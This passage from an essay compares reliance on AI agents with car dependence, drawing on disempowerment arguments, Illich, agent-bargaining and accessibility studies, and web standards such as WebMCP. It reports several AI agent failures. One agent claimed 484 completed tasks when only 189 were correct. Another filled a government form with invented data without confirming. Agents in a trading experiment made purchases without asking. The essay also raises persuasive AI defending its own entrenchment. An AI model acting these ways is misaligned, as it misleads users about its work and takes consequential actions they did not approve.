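The best reason to doubt the argument is that political power follows economic usefulness only loosely. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, but elected governments are careful not to offend them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, as AI systems draft the laws and automated police make protest futile. No country has ever had a population that could mostly vote but whose work was hardly needed, so no historical case can settle the question.

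Others doubt that AI will replace people so thoroughly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which AI takes over particular jobs but leaves the basic economy as it is, with people taking part "if only as consumers". But people who only consume still need an income from somewhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. Progress since 2025 has given little reason to doubt that assumption, but the scenarios depend on it, because people keep some leverage as long as essential work needs them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone, which would leave some time to respond.

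The claim that the loss would be permanent is the hardest to support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic way to regain it, and notes that dependence need not lead to that. By this standard car dependence was never permanent, since a town without a bus or a nearby shop could still elect a council to change the rules. Dependence on AI could make such a loss permanent only if AI also weakened elections, strikes and boycotts.

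### AI that argues for its own use

*[LLM|car]-centric [websites|cities]*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains the worry that a persuasive AI could defend a world arranged around AI. In its example, planners proposed putting everyday needs within 15 minutes of people's homes, and a conspiracy theory soon spread that residents would need permission to leave their zone. Language models can invent such theories too, and a meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier ones) cited in the post found the models about as persuasive as people. The post concludes that "if we do get stuck, we're not getting un-stuck".

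The author concedes that people seem to dislike AI-written material when they notice it, though noticing is getting harder. The author also concedes that it is harder to show that design centred on language models harms people than to show that the models can persuade them.

The bigger weakness is that both sides can use persuasive AI. A resident who wants to save a bank branch can get a chatbot to make the best case for keeping it. AI would protect its own position only if most systems leaned the same way, or if one side had far more of them. The companies that sell AI have a motive to bring this about, much as carmakers did when they supplied newspapers with accident figures in 1924. Models could also come to share a bias without anyone intending it. Laurito and colleagues found that models prefer model-written advertisements, for example, though that is far from a campaign to keep people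 dependent on AI. Nobody appears to have tested whether models also favour AI when a council asks them if it should keep its enquiry desk open.

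## When people have access only through a machine

A resident who can get a parking permit by asking an agent may not care whether the council keeps its enquiry desk open, since the desk was only a way to get the permit. People have always relied on others to reach some important things. Few house buyers look at the land register themselves, and most people who go to court hire a lawyer to speak for them. An agent that did the same work for a few pence, at midnight, would look like an improvement on both the desk and the lawyer.

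Lee also hopes that once machines do more of the work, people will build more places purely for beauty, play, learning and community. He thinks driverless cars may free some city land too, because they can drop off their passengers and leave. By his figure, parking takes up about 22 percent of the land in cities of more than a million people. Narrower roads could make room for wider sidewalks or bike lanes.

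Something similar happened when shipping companies switched to containers. Cargo left the Brooklyn piers for larger terminals in New Jersey, and a public park now stands where the ships unloaded. The last cargo ships left in 1983, but the park did not open until 2010, with public money. Few people had wanted to visit a working pier, but people go to a bank or a benefits office to ask questions, argue and sometimes refuse what they are offered, so they lose more when that work moves into a space for machines.

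### Radical monopoly

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Illich argues that people can get what they want and still lose something. If one company sells all the soft drinks in a country, a thirsty person can still drink water. He calls a monopoly radical only when a soft drink is her only way to quench her thirst. In his view, cars had a radical monopoly in Los Angeles because they had practically ruled out walking and cycling there, whichever company made them.

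He used undertakers in Mexico to show how such a monopoly begins. A generation earlier, families had held the wake and the funeral themselves and hired only a gravedigger and a priest. The first funeral homes struggled to find customers. In the 1960s they gained control of new cemeteries and sold packages that included the casket, the service and embalming. Legislators then began to make the funeral homes' services compulsory.

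A radical monopoly can form without a conspiracy. In *Energy and Equity* (1973), Illich describes South American countries where schools, employers and public offices had begun turning away people without shoes. The shoe industry had not asked for this; officials saw bare feet as a sign of indifference to progress. Similarly, a council could stop accepting applications from people without an AI agent simply because its staff found the agents' forms tidier.

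Illich thought people would still depend on machines even if everyone had equal access to them. He imagined free, fast public transport for everyone, with no special seat even for the president. The passengers would be equal, but none could get anywhere on foot. By this reasoning, giving everyone the same excellent agent would end the inequality between users but leave them all dependent on it.

His argument goes too far if it treats every lost ability as a harm. Few people in cities could draw water from a well, and hardly anyone minds, because the tap is cheap and reliable and makes no choices for them. An agent does make choices, such as which flight to book or how to describe someone's illness on a form. We should therefore be more wary of depending on an agent than on a tap, though much less so for reordering printer paper than for claiming benefits.

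Illich also accepted motors for the sick, the old and the "just plain lazy", as long as they stayed slow and left room for people moving under their own power. He compared this to a pulley that lifts some people uphill without pushing the climbers off the path. An AI agent would meet his condition if it worked alongside an ordinary form that people could still fill in themselves.

### Less than five miles an hour

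The best-known passage in *Energy and Equity* is a sum. Illich wrote that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles:

7,500 miles / 1,600 hours = 4.7 miles per hour

This is only a little faster than walking. The division is correct, but Illich doesn't break down the hours. He also says the man spends four hours a day on his car, which comes to 1,460 hours a year.

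He admits to leaving out time spent in hospitals, traffic courts and garages, which would make the car slower still. He does not mention that walking the same distance at three miles per hour would take 2,500 hours a year, 900 more than the car by his own figures. A bicycle at ten miles per hour would take 750 hours, which supports his preference for bicycles, at least for people who can ride one. His figures also don't separate out the miles people needed to travel only because cars had spread their homes, jobs and shops apart.

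The result depends on wages. The American Automobile Association estimated that owning and driving a new car for 15,000 miles cost $11,577 in 2025. Someone who earns $36 an hour before tax, about the average in American private firms, works 322 hours to pay for it. Driving the distance at 30 miles per hour takes another 500 hours, so the overall speed, including the time spent working, is about 18 miles per hour. On the federal minimum wage of $7.25, paying for the same car takes 1,597 hours of work and the overall speed falls to about seven miles per hour. People on low wages usually buy older, cheaper cars, so the real gap is smaller.

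### People without a car or a capable agent

In 2023 the United States had about 335 million residents and about 238 million licensed drivers, so nearly 100 million people had no licence. Around two thirds of them were children under 16, but more than 30 million were old enough to drive in most states. About 8 percent of households, roughly 11 million, had no car. Some had chosen not to have one, particularly in New York City, where more than half of households have no car. Others could not afford a car, or were too old or ill to drive. In most suburbs they depend on lifts, taxis or a bus that may come once an hour.

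People without a capable agent are harder to count, because using one doesn't require a licence. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Price can also exclude people who are online. When OpenAI released its first browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025, only subscribers who paid $200 a month could use it. Similar tools have since become much cheaper, so this gap may close faster than the gap in car ownership did.

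A good agent is also of little use at a shop that does not allow it. One user of AppleVis, a forum for blind people who use Apple products, had hoped ChatGPT's agent would order groceries from Amazon but found that it could not. This is only one person's account, but Amazon also sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon's site for customers.

### Stock exchanges after the hand traders

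Share trading comes closest to being a service completely rebuilt for machines. In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange handled 79 percent of the trading in the shares listed there, much of it through people on its floor, and a small order took about ten seconds. By October 2009 electronic competitors had cut the exchange's share to 25 percent, and a small order took 0.7 seconds, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets. When the exchange closed its floor in March 2020 because of Covid, trading continued for two months with nobody there.

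Small investors mostly gained. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied a change in 2003, when the exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, so computer programs could react to them faster. The exchange made the change for a few shares in January and the rest by the end of May, which let the researchers compare shares that had switched with shares that had not. More trading by programs narrowed the spread between buying and selling prices, which is a cost to anyone who trades. The effect was clear for large companies but not small ones. Orders and other electronic messages about the largest companies' shares rose from about 35 a minute in 2001 to about 250 at the end of 2005.

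Costs also fell for reasons other than programs. In 2001 American exchanges began to set prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which allowed smaller spreads. Competition also pushed down brokers' fees, and in October 2019 Charles Schwab cut its online commission from $4.95 to zero.

The new market also brought races too fast for any person to enter. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) examined nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange from 2015, including the failed attempts to trade that ordinary records omit. Whenever a price went out of date, several firms' programs raced to trade on it. These races happened about once a minute for each large company's shares, and most commonly lasted between five and ten millionths of a second. They made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for over 80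 percent of the wins and losses. The researchers estimate that the races cost investors about 0.005 percent of the value of each trade, or 50 pence on £10,000 of shares. That is far less than most small investors used to pay in commission, but the researchers estimate that it adds up to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The SEC and the futures regulator traced the crash to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. A five-second pause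 in futures trading stopped the fall in futures prices. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

During the crash, more than 20,000 share trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades but let the others stand, so an investor whose shares had sold at half their earlier price got nothing back.

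Small investors are still better off overall, but shares suit machines unusually well. Shares of the same type in a company are identical, and an investor mostly cares about the price. Small investors also never lost a right to trade on the floor, because they had always needed a broker. Flats, jobs and care homes differ in ways that a price doesn't capture, and people are used to judging them in person.

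### Agents of unequal strength

Investors can buy at nearly the same price whichever broker they use, but the result of bargaining depends on who does it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. They gave the buyer's agent a budget and the seller's agent an estimated wholesale price. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as a strong model and compared sales in which both sides used it with sales in which one side used a weaker model.

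Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with a weak agent received 7 to 14 percent less. These averages cover prices of around $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect the houses. The choice of model mattered less to buyers than to sellers throughout the experiment, which suggests that a shopper may not need the best agent. Weak agents also made mistakes that a cautious person would avoid. GPT-3.5 exceeded the buyer's budget in 6 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in 12 percent. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price.

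The weakest of these models, GPT-3.5, was already old in 2025, and no real person owned the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained for a week without checking back with them. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of three comparison markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

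People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, on an average price of about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference, so people could not make up for a weaker model that way.

Hardly anyone noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, but chance could easily produce that split. Anthropic sells both models and gains if customers want the stronger one. The participants were colleagues trading things they could do without, and people might examine the price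 of a car more closely.

Using any agent may also put people at a disadvantage. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports experiments in which players presented as AI earned about 18 percent less than players presented as human. The gap remained when the researchers described the AI players as delegates acting for people. It might fade as delegation becomes normal, or if the other side also sends an agent.

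*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for inequality between agents, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Strong sellers would have little reason to accept the credentials. The paper also leaves open whether unequal agents are worse than existing inequalities. Online platforms have great power over their users, and an agent that works for the user could reduce it. A shy person with a mediocre agent may also get a better price than she would by haggling herself.

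### Agents as aids for blind users

The case for delegated access is strongest where the human route never worked properly. A screen reader goes through a page one item at a time, so someone who relies on it may spend minutes looking for a button that a sighted person sees at once. Agents struggle under similar limits. In *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), their success rate fell from 78.3 percent to 41.7 percent when they could use only a keyboard, and to 28.3 percent when they saw the screen through a magnifier. The agents had no training in working this way, but the drop suggests that the interfaces cause much of the trouble.

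Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave four blind and low-vision people an agent to use on everyday websites for a week. In a later comparison the participants completed 40 percent of tasks with the agent and 25 percent with only a screen reader. The agent took 42 seconds per task and the screen reader 217. Suppose that a user tries the agent first and falls back on the screen reader whenever it fails. If p is the agent's chance of success, this saves time on average when

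42 + (1 − p) × 217 < 217

or when p is above 19 percent. Even a poor agent is therefore worth trying, provided that the user can tell when it has failed and the website still works with a screen reader.

Participants often could not tell whether the agent had done a task correctly. It reported completing 484 tasks, but Peng and colleagues found that it had done only 189 of them correctly. Many of the others had several possible answers. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, for example, the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. In 95 percent of such cases, participants never learned that they had a choice.

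The agent in that study ran on GPT-4, and newer ones do better. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, followed eight blind people who used an agent based on GPT-5 for three weeks, mostly in office programs such as Word and Excel. It completed 52.5 percent of 1,258 commands and part of another 34 percent. It once wrongly told a user that Word had no setting for custom margins. Some participants would not use it for banking, passwords or personal documents, and some stopped asking for kinds of work it had repeatedly failed at, so the success rate leaves out tasks that people did not trust it with. Besides having work done for them, participants wanted help learning programs and recovering from errors.

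A more recent agent was pleasant to use but no more careful. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched a computer engineer with very little sight use the Comet browser by voice in May 2026. He liked how naturally he could talk to it and expected such tools to matter a great deal for access. But on a public administration website, Comet filled in a form with invented data without asking him to confirm it. The study covered one session with one expert, so it shows that the error happens but not how often.

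### Can the person see, undo, switch and do it by hand?

These cases suggest four tests of whether delegated access leaves people in control. Someone who uses an agent should be able to see what it did, undo it, switch to another agent, and do the task by hand if necessary.

To see what an agent did, people also need to see which options it passed over. American brokers must send customers a record of each trade, which is enough for shares because the price is most of what customers need to know. A receipt for sparkling water would not have shown Peng's participant the other flavours. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, raise a similar objection to chatbots, which usually give one answer where a search engine would list several sources. A full log of an agent's actions does not solve this, since few people would read hundreds of lines. Peng's participants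 had such a log and found that it seldom showed accurately whether a task had succeeded. A short list of the rejected options would be more useful.

It is easy to undo a formatting change in a document and hard to undo a payment or a statement to a government office. Peng's participants wanted explicit confirmation when a task ended, and Peng and colleagues suggest a prompt that lets the user accept or undo the result. If an action can't be reversed, the agent has to ask before taking it. In *Project Deal*, agents never asked, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he owned.

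Asking users has drawbacks too. Peng and colleagues built an agent, Morae, that pauses when a user's wishes are unclear. It correctly handled 65.6 percent of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with 50.8 percent for OpenAI's Operator, but 44.8 percent of the tasks that didn't, compared with 55.5 percent for Operator. An agent that interrupts too often may also teach people to approve its requests without reading them.

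Being able to switch agents helps little if people cannot tell a good one from a bad one, as in *Project Deal*. People also need to be able to take their records with them. An American investor can usually move a whole portfolio to another broker in about a week. An agent that has learned someone's allergies, budget and handwriting over three years is harder to replace unless its maker lets her export that information. Services can also limit the choice of agent. If a shop admits only its own agent, the customer has to rely on the seller to bargain for her, and agents can no longer weaken the power of platforms.

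People can do a task by hand only if the human route still exists, it works with tools such as screen readers, and they remember how to use it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that relying on chatbots gradually weakens both the skill and the motivation to work things out unaided. They base this on other people's research on thinking and writing, so it is less certain for errands such as renewing a licence. In a better-known example, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could dull their skills.

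Most people will never practise their errands the way pilots practise landings, and they don't need to. If someone gives an agent 200 tasks a year and it fails at one in 50, she has four left to do herself. She could manage those with a plain form or a clerk who knows the form. A clerk would also help people who never managed the form, if the office still employs clerks and people have a right to ask for one.

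## Designs that serve people and machines together

A shop that uses the same order form for customers and their AI agents has to fix it for both when it breaks. Disability campaigners have long known a similar effect, usually illustrated by the curb cut, the short slope that joins a sidewalk to the roadway. Wheelchair users fought for curb cuts, and people with prams, suitcases and bicycles now use them every day, as do delivery robots.

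### Berkeley's first ramps

In the 1960s a group of disabled students lived in the only building at the University of California, Berkeley, that could house wheelchair users. They drove heavy motorised wheelchairs in the roadway or had friends drag them over the curbs. The city got its first curb cuts partly by luck, as Williamson (2012) recounts in *Designing Berkeley’s Wheelchair Route, 1970-1974*. After riots in 1969 over People's Park, a plot of university land, the city rebuilt the Telegraph Avenue shopping district with wider sidewalks, and a new building code called for ramps at the corners.

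The ramps were wide and flat, which helped wheelchair users but caused trouble for blind people, who felt for the curb to find the end of the sidewalk. They also pointed diagonally into the junction, towards turning cars. For the second round, disabled residents mapped more than 100 sites and proposed a steep, narrow cut outside the main crossing area. It was harder to use in a wheelchair, but blind people could still feel the curb. Berkeley's later ramps have a textured surface, often with yellow bumps, that people can feel underfoot.

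*The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People* (Zong and Elavsky, 2026) describes activists who, instead of waiting for the city, poured their own cement ramps at night while police threatened to arrest them. ArchDaily credits this pressure for the first official curb cut, which it dates to 1972, later than Williamson does. Kalamazoo, Michigan, had put in a few curb cuts in the 1940s, but Berkeley built the first planned route. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 later required towns across the country to build ramps.

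The "curb cut effect" occurs when a feature made for disabled people helps everyone. It depends on users needing the same thing and not getting in each other's way. People with prams and people in wheelchairs both need a slope, but blind walkers needed the edge that the first ramps removed. A ramp has room for only one wheelchair or robot at a time, as Ackerman found in Pittsburgh. Any number of visitors can use a label on a web page at once, so shared designs should be easier to achieve on the web than on the sidewalk.

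### One button, three users

Suppose a developer writes the "Add to basket" button on a shop's page as an ordinary HTML button containing those words. The browser reads the HTML and builds a full model of the page, called the Document Object Model (DOM). It then uses the DOM to draw what a sighted customer sees, with the words in a green rectangle.

The browser also computes the accessibility tree from the same DOM. The tree leaves out most of the page, such as boxes that exist only for layout, and keeps the headings, links, form fields, buttons and image descriptions. Each entry has a role (button), a name ("Add to basket") and a state (available or greyed out), and some have a longer description. The browser passes the tree to the operating system, where a screen reader reads it and says something like "Add to basket, button". An agent's software can take a text copy of the same tree, in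 which each control has a reference number. The model reads the line for the button and replies with an instruction to click that number.

The developer could instead draw a basket icon in a plain box and attach a script that responds to clicks. The page looks just as good, but the tree now has no button or name for the icon. A blind customer may never learn that the icon does anything, and Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* warns site owners that an agent that depends on the tree has the same difficulty.

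Not every agent depends on the accessibility tree. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026) contrasts Playwright MCP, a Microsoft tool that lets a model operate a browser entirely through the tree, with OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which works mainly from screenshots. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to developers, describes modern agents as combining both. An agent that works from screenshots can recognise a basket icon with no label, so if most agents worked that way, a shop could serve them well and still shut out its blind customers.

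*Affora* is a set of ready-made page components for people and agents. When Gao (2026) tried it on interfaces that other people had designed, agents did better where the original design hid an action or left the state of a task unclear, but the changes had limited effect elsewhere. A site that already serves screen reader users well may therefore have little to add for agents.

### A text file or a list of actions

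Svelte, a toolkit for building websites, offers AI systems a plain text version of its documentation, following the llms.txt approach. Zong and Elavsky object that such files flatten a page into text with nothing to navigate by, whereas screen reader users jump between headings and need links that describe where they lead. This is a little harsh, because the llms.txt format does mark headings and links. But browsers normally show the file as raw text, so a screen reader can't use those marks to move around.

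A text copy also holds only the words. An agent can learn a lamp's price from it but can't order the lamp, as Search Engine Journal notes, because the copy has no buttons. If staff maintain the copy by hand, it can go out of date when the page changes.

With WebMCP, the agent gets a list of actions from the page that the person has open. Jones (2026), in *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP*, gives the example of a site with an article search box. The site registers a search tool that runs the same code as the box, so the agent's results appear on the page, where the person can read them and change the query. In a simpler version, which the designers are still working out, the developer adds a few attributes to an existing form, and the browser builds the tool from the form's fields. The agent fills in the fields, and the person presses the submit button unless the developer has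 turned on automatic submission.

Weiss (2026), who built the WebMCP tools for Shopify shops, argues in *Why WebMCP matters* that sharing a page with an agent is the best way for people to keep control, because only then can they take over at any point. When an agent calls a company's server directly, the person sees only its report.

The WebKit team at Apple accepts that agents struggle with pages made for people but rejects a separate layer of tools as the solution. The team argues that if an agent can't work out what a page does, the page's HTML is missing something, and developers should add it there so that people, assistive technology and agents all benefit. The team also doubts that tools would be reliable, since an agent still has to choose one by its description. The draft itself says there is "no guarantee" that a tool does what its description states, in a passage Hidde quotes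 in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*.

Some travellers can't operate the booking site's pop-up calendar. WebKit's approach would replace it with a standard date field, which a person can type into, a screen reader can announce and an agent can fill. With WebMCP, the site could leave the calendar as it is and register a booking tool for agents. That would let travellers with an agent get their tickets, but it wouldn't help those without one.

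HTML has elements for a date and a checkbox, but none for rotating a 3D model or comparing two laptops on battery life. Calling a tool also takes less computation than browsing. The designers chose tools for these reasons, but Farolino (2026), an editor of the specification, wrote in August that W3C reviewers kept asking why they had not proposed "more HTML semantics" instead.

Gustafson suggests a compromise in *WebMCP Should Prioritize People over Agents*. A developer would mark a form as open to agents, and the browser would build the tool from the labels already written for people. Instructions meant only for agents would be a last resort. This looks better than either side's position because developers who wanted to attract agents would first have to label their forms properly for people. It would also avoid having two descriptions of the same button that become inconsistent. There is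 still time to adopt the compromise, since WebMCP is only a draft and is still changing. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several parts that WebMCP's designers removed or moved within a few months.

### Disabled people asked first

Zong and Elavsky's main objection goes beyond llms.txt. Web accessibility guidelines have called for structured, machine-readable pages for decades, and most site owners ignored them, but developers are keen to provide something similar now that AI companies want it. The needs of disabled people and AI agents also overlap less than they seem to. Models that can look at pictures have less use for the written image descriptions that blind people rely on. Pale grey text on a white background is hard for people with poor sight to read but makes no difference to an agent that reads the tree.

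Zong and Elavsky fear that developers will take "machine-readable" to mean "accessible" and do no further work. They also object to the idea that disabled people's needs should wait for a "commercial co-signer". A label helps a blind customer whatever the shop owner's reason for adding it, but an owner who added labels only for agents would have no motive to keep them up once agents stopped needing them.

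Zong and Elavsky find the same pattern on the roads. At a press demonstration in Los Angeles in 2016, a partly self-driving Volvo would not move because its cameras couldn't detect the faded lane markings. The head of Volvo's North American business reportedly shouted at the mayor, "You need to paint the bloody roads here!" General Motors had told Congress in 2013 that self-driving cars needed clearly marked lanes. In 2022 the Federal Highway Administration set a minimum standard for how well the lines on faster roads must reflect headlights. They attribute this largely to the self-driving industry and point out that human drivers had needed it all along.

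They give the industry too much credit. Congress ordered a standard of this kind in 1992, and the agency published its first proposal in 2010. Self-driving companies may have sped up the rule, but they didn't start it. Lane markings are still a good example of a shared design, because people and machines need the same bright line and use by one doesn't leave less for the other. However, the markings help only people who drive or ride, and do little for someone waiting to cross the road.

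Zong and Elavsky want accessibility experts to lead the redesign of the web for machines. *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the W3C is considering a working group on the agentic web, and that the draft charter lists two accessibility groups among those it should coordinate with. Coordination is a weaker role than leadership. Flanagan, a digital identity consultant who discussed the matter at a W3C meeting in Dublin, thinks the effect on accessibility could be good, bad or negligible.

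### A million home pages

If companies were already improving their sites for agents in ways that also help disabled people, the web should be getting more accessible. Every February, WebAIM tests the home pages of the million most popular sites with a program that looks for barriers such as unlabelled form fields.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home pages with detected failures | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
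| Detected errors per page | 56.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Elements per page | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Errors per page rose by 10.1 percent in 2026, mostly returning to their 2024 level after falling by 10.3 percent the year before. The share of pages with failures followed the same pattern. WebAIM concluded from the 2026 figures that the web had become less accessible in a year, but Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, thinks a statistician would put the change in the share of failing pages down to normal variation. With a million pages, the change can't be sampling error, but the list of popular sites changes every year, which can move the result by itself.

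Pages also had 14 percent more elements in 2026 than in 2025. (Search Engine Journal reports 22.5 percent growth in one year, but that figure matches the growth since 2024.) Errors therefore became slightly rarer per element but more common per page. The count per page matters more to a blind visitor, who has to get past every barrier between her and what she came for.

The survey can't show that agents caused the rise. It didn't record which sites had adapted to agents, so those sites can't be compared with the rest. It also took place in February 2026, before Google announced its audit for agents. A program that checks only home pages misses most checkouts, where an agent's needs would matter most, and WebAIM (2025) warns that a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible.

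The kinds of error also don't suggest much influence from agents. The share of pages with empty buttons rose from 29.6 to 30.6 percent, and the share with unlabelled form fields from 48.2 to 51 percent. Both errors hinder agents as well as blind people, so they would probably have become less common if site owners were fixing pages for agents. Missing image descriptions did become less common, but low-contrast text, which affects people far more than agents, increased the most, from 79.1 to 83.9 percent of pages.

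AI may have had more effect as a builder of websites than as a visitor to them. WebAIM blames larger pages partly on outside code libraries and partly on "vibe coding", in which people have a model write the code. In tests for Chrome for Developers' *Top 10 things AI gets wrong in web development*, coding agents passed 52 percent of checks on their own and 91 percent with Google's guidance installed. Google wrote both the guidance and the checks, and many of the checks have nothing to do with accessibility. A common mistake was to open a new window on the page without moving the keyboard focus into it, which leaves a screen reader user on the content behind it. WebAIM's explanation is plausible but hard to test because, according to HTTP Archive, which surveys how sites are built, nobody can reliably tell which sites AI helped to make.

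The good score with guidance suggests that the same tools could improve accessibility if their users asked for it. In *Will agentic browsing scoring actually help accessibility for people?*, Cerovac (2026) similarly argues that Google's audit could encourage better pages, but only where someone on the team understands accessibility and checks the result.

### When the label is wrong

The web consultancy Merj has tested the link between accessibility and agents more directly. Its researchers gave agents a task on a page, let them choose their own steps, and recorded what they clicked and whether the page changed as it should have. They ran 100 purpose-built tests, then tried several models repeatedly on live sites, as Zecchini (2026) reports in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*.

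In one test the researchers gave two buttons misleading labels in ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that change how a control appears in the accessibility tree. A sighted person sees no difference. Asked to save a document, one agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs. A screen reader user would probably have made the same mistake, because an ARIA label replaces the visible words in the tree.

The test used deliberately false labels. It shows that at least one agent relied on the tree over the words on the screen, but it doesn't measure how often real sites mislead agents. Zecchini found more broadly that a large share of agents' failures came from problems that accessibility specialists already fix, such as controls without names or pages that give no sign that an action has worked. Merj sells help with these problems. The work began in November 2025, and Zecchini warns that an agent that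 failed a test in December might pass it now.

False labels are a practical danger because OpenAI has advised developers to add ARIA so that its agent can understand their pages. The accessibility specialist Roselli thinks this will make the web worse (*OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, 2025). The W3C's first rule of ARIA is to use an ordinary HTML element wherever one exists, since its role is already built in. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 errors and pages without it averaged 42. This doesn't prove that ARIA causes errors, because complicated pages tend to have more of both. But a developer who adds labels in bulk for agents, without listening to the page in a screen reader, could easily add wrong ones. Site owners might also write labels to sell to agents, much as some once filled image descriptions with keywords for search engines. Blind visitors would then have to listen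 to the advertising.

Zecchini also found a reason why changes that help agents may not automatically help people. A person who can't use a form may complain, and the owner then learns what to fix. When an agent fails, it usually reports only to its user, who finishes the task by hand or gives up. The owner sees an odd visit in the traffic figures, or mistakes an agent that tried a form eleven times for a persistent customer. Site owners would still learn more about where their pages fail by watching disabled people use them.

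### Complete Streets

American cities have tried to write shared design into policy. A Complete Streets policy commits a city or state to plan its roads for people travelling on foot, by bicycle and by bus as well as by car, including disabled people. Campaigners coined the term in 2003, and more than 1,700 towns, counties, states and other bodies now have such a policy.

The streets that cities have rebuilt are usually safer. In 2015 Smart Growth America, which promotes such projects, gathered data on 37 of them and found that collisions fell in 70 percent and injuries in 56 percent. It could include only projects that someone had measured, so the sample probably favours successful ones. The most common change, the "road diet", turns four lanes into two with a turning lane between them and often leaves room for bicycles. Studies for the Federal Highway Administration found 47 percent fewer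 crashes on converted roads in Iowa and 19 percent fewer in California and Washington State. After Orlando converted Edgewater Drive in 2002, the crash rate fell by 34 percent and pedestrian counts rose by 23 percent. Car traffic fell by 12 percent, though some cars may have moved to other streets.

Adopting a policy is much easier than rebuilding a street. Many policies apply only when a city is already rebuilding a road, and allow exceptions for cost or traffic. A city that rebuilds 2 percent of its streets a year would need 50 years to reach them all. American drivers killed far more pedestrians in 2024 than in 2009, although most of the policies were adopted during that period. As with the survey of home pages, we can't know from the national total what would have happened without the policies, but it shows that they haven't been enough to prevent the increase.

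Space is the other obstacle. A Complete Street must fit everyone into a fixed width, so a bus lane or a wider sidewalk often takes a lane from drivers, who object. Web forms don't have this problem. A good default in developers' tools could reach most of the web within a decade, as companies rewrite their sites.

Los Angeles adopted a plan in 2015 for hundreds of miles of bus lanes, bicycle lanes and safer crossings. By March 2024, the city had built about 5 percent of it, according to Streets for All, a local campaign group. That month, nearly two thirds of voters backed a measure that requires the city to add the planned improvements whenever it repaves at least an eighth of a mile of a street in the plan. Residents can sue if the city does not.

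## Laws and prices that keep a human route open

Good designs often need legal backing, such as the right to sue that Los Angeles voters gave residents. Governments have given residents the power to refuse a machine route, charged for the space machines use, repealed rules that made everyone accommodate machines, and guaranteed a route that works without a machine. Cities tried these measures on cars long enough ago to measure some results, but most of the AI counterparts are only a few years old.

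### Freeways that residents stopped

State and federal engineers almost completely controlled where the first urban Interstates went. Brinkman and Lin report that residents protested in at least 50 cities once construction reached them. In one survey, the US Department of Transportation recorded 123 revolts between October 1967 and June 1968. In New York, the writer Jane Jacobs helped stop an expressway across Lower Manhattan.

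Congress gradually gave the protesters more power. Later highway laws required public hearings and reviews of a road's effects on the economy, the environment and historic places. Cities had an incentive to accept Interstates because Washington paid 90 percent of the cost. Congress weakened that incentive in 1973 by letting cities give up an unwanted Interstate and spend the money on public transport.

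To see whether this changed anything, Brinkman and Lin compared the federal route plan of 1955 with the Interstates that states actually built in 50 cities. For each neighbourhood, they measured the distance to the nearest planned freeway and to the nearest finished one. The correlation between the two distances would be 1 if every freeway had followed the plan. Within ten miles of the city centre, it was 0.85 for freeways opened by 1957 and 0.68 for those opened by 1993. Farther out, states mostly followed the plan.

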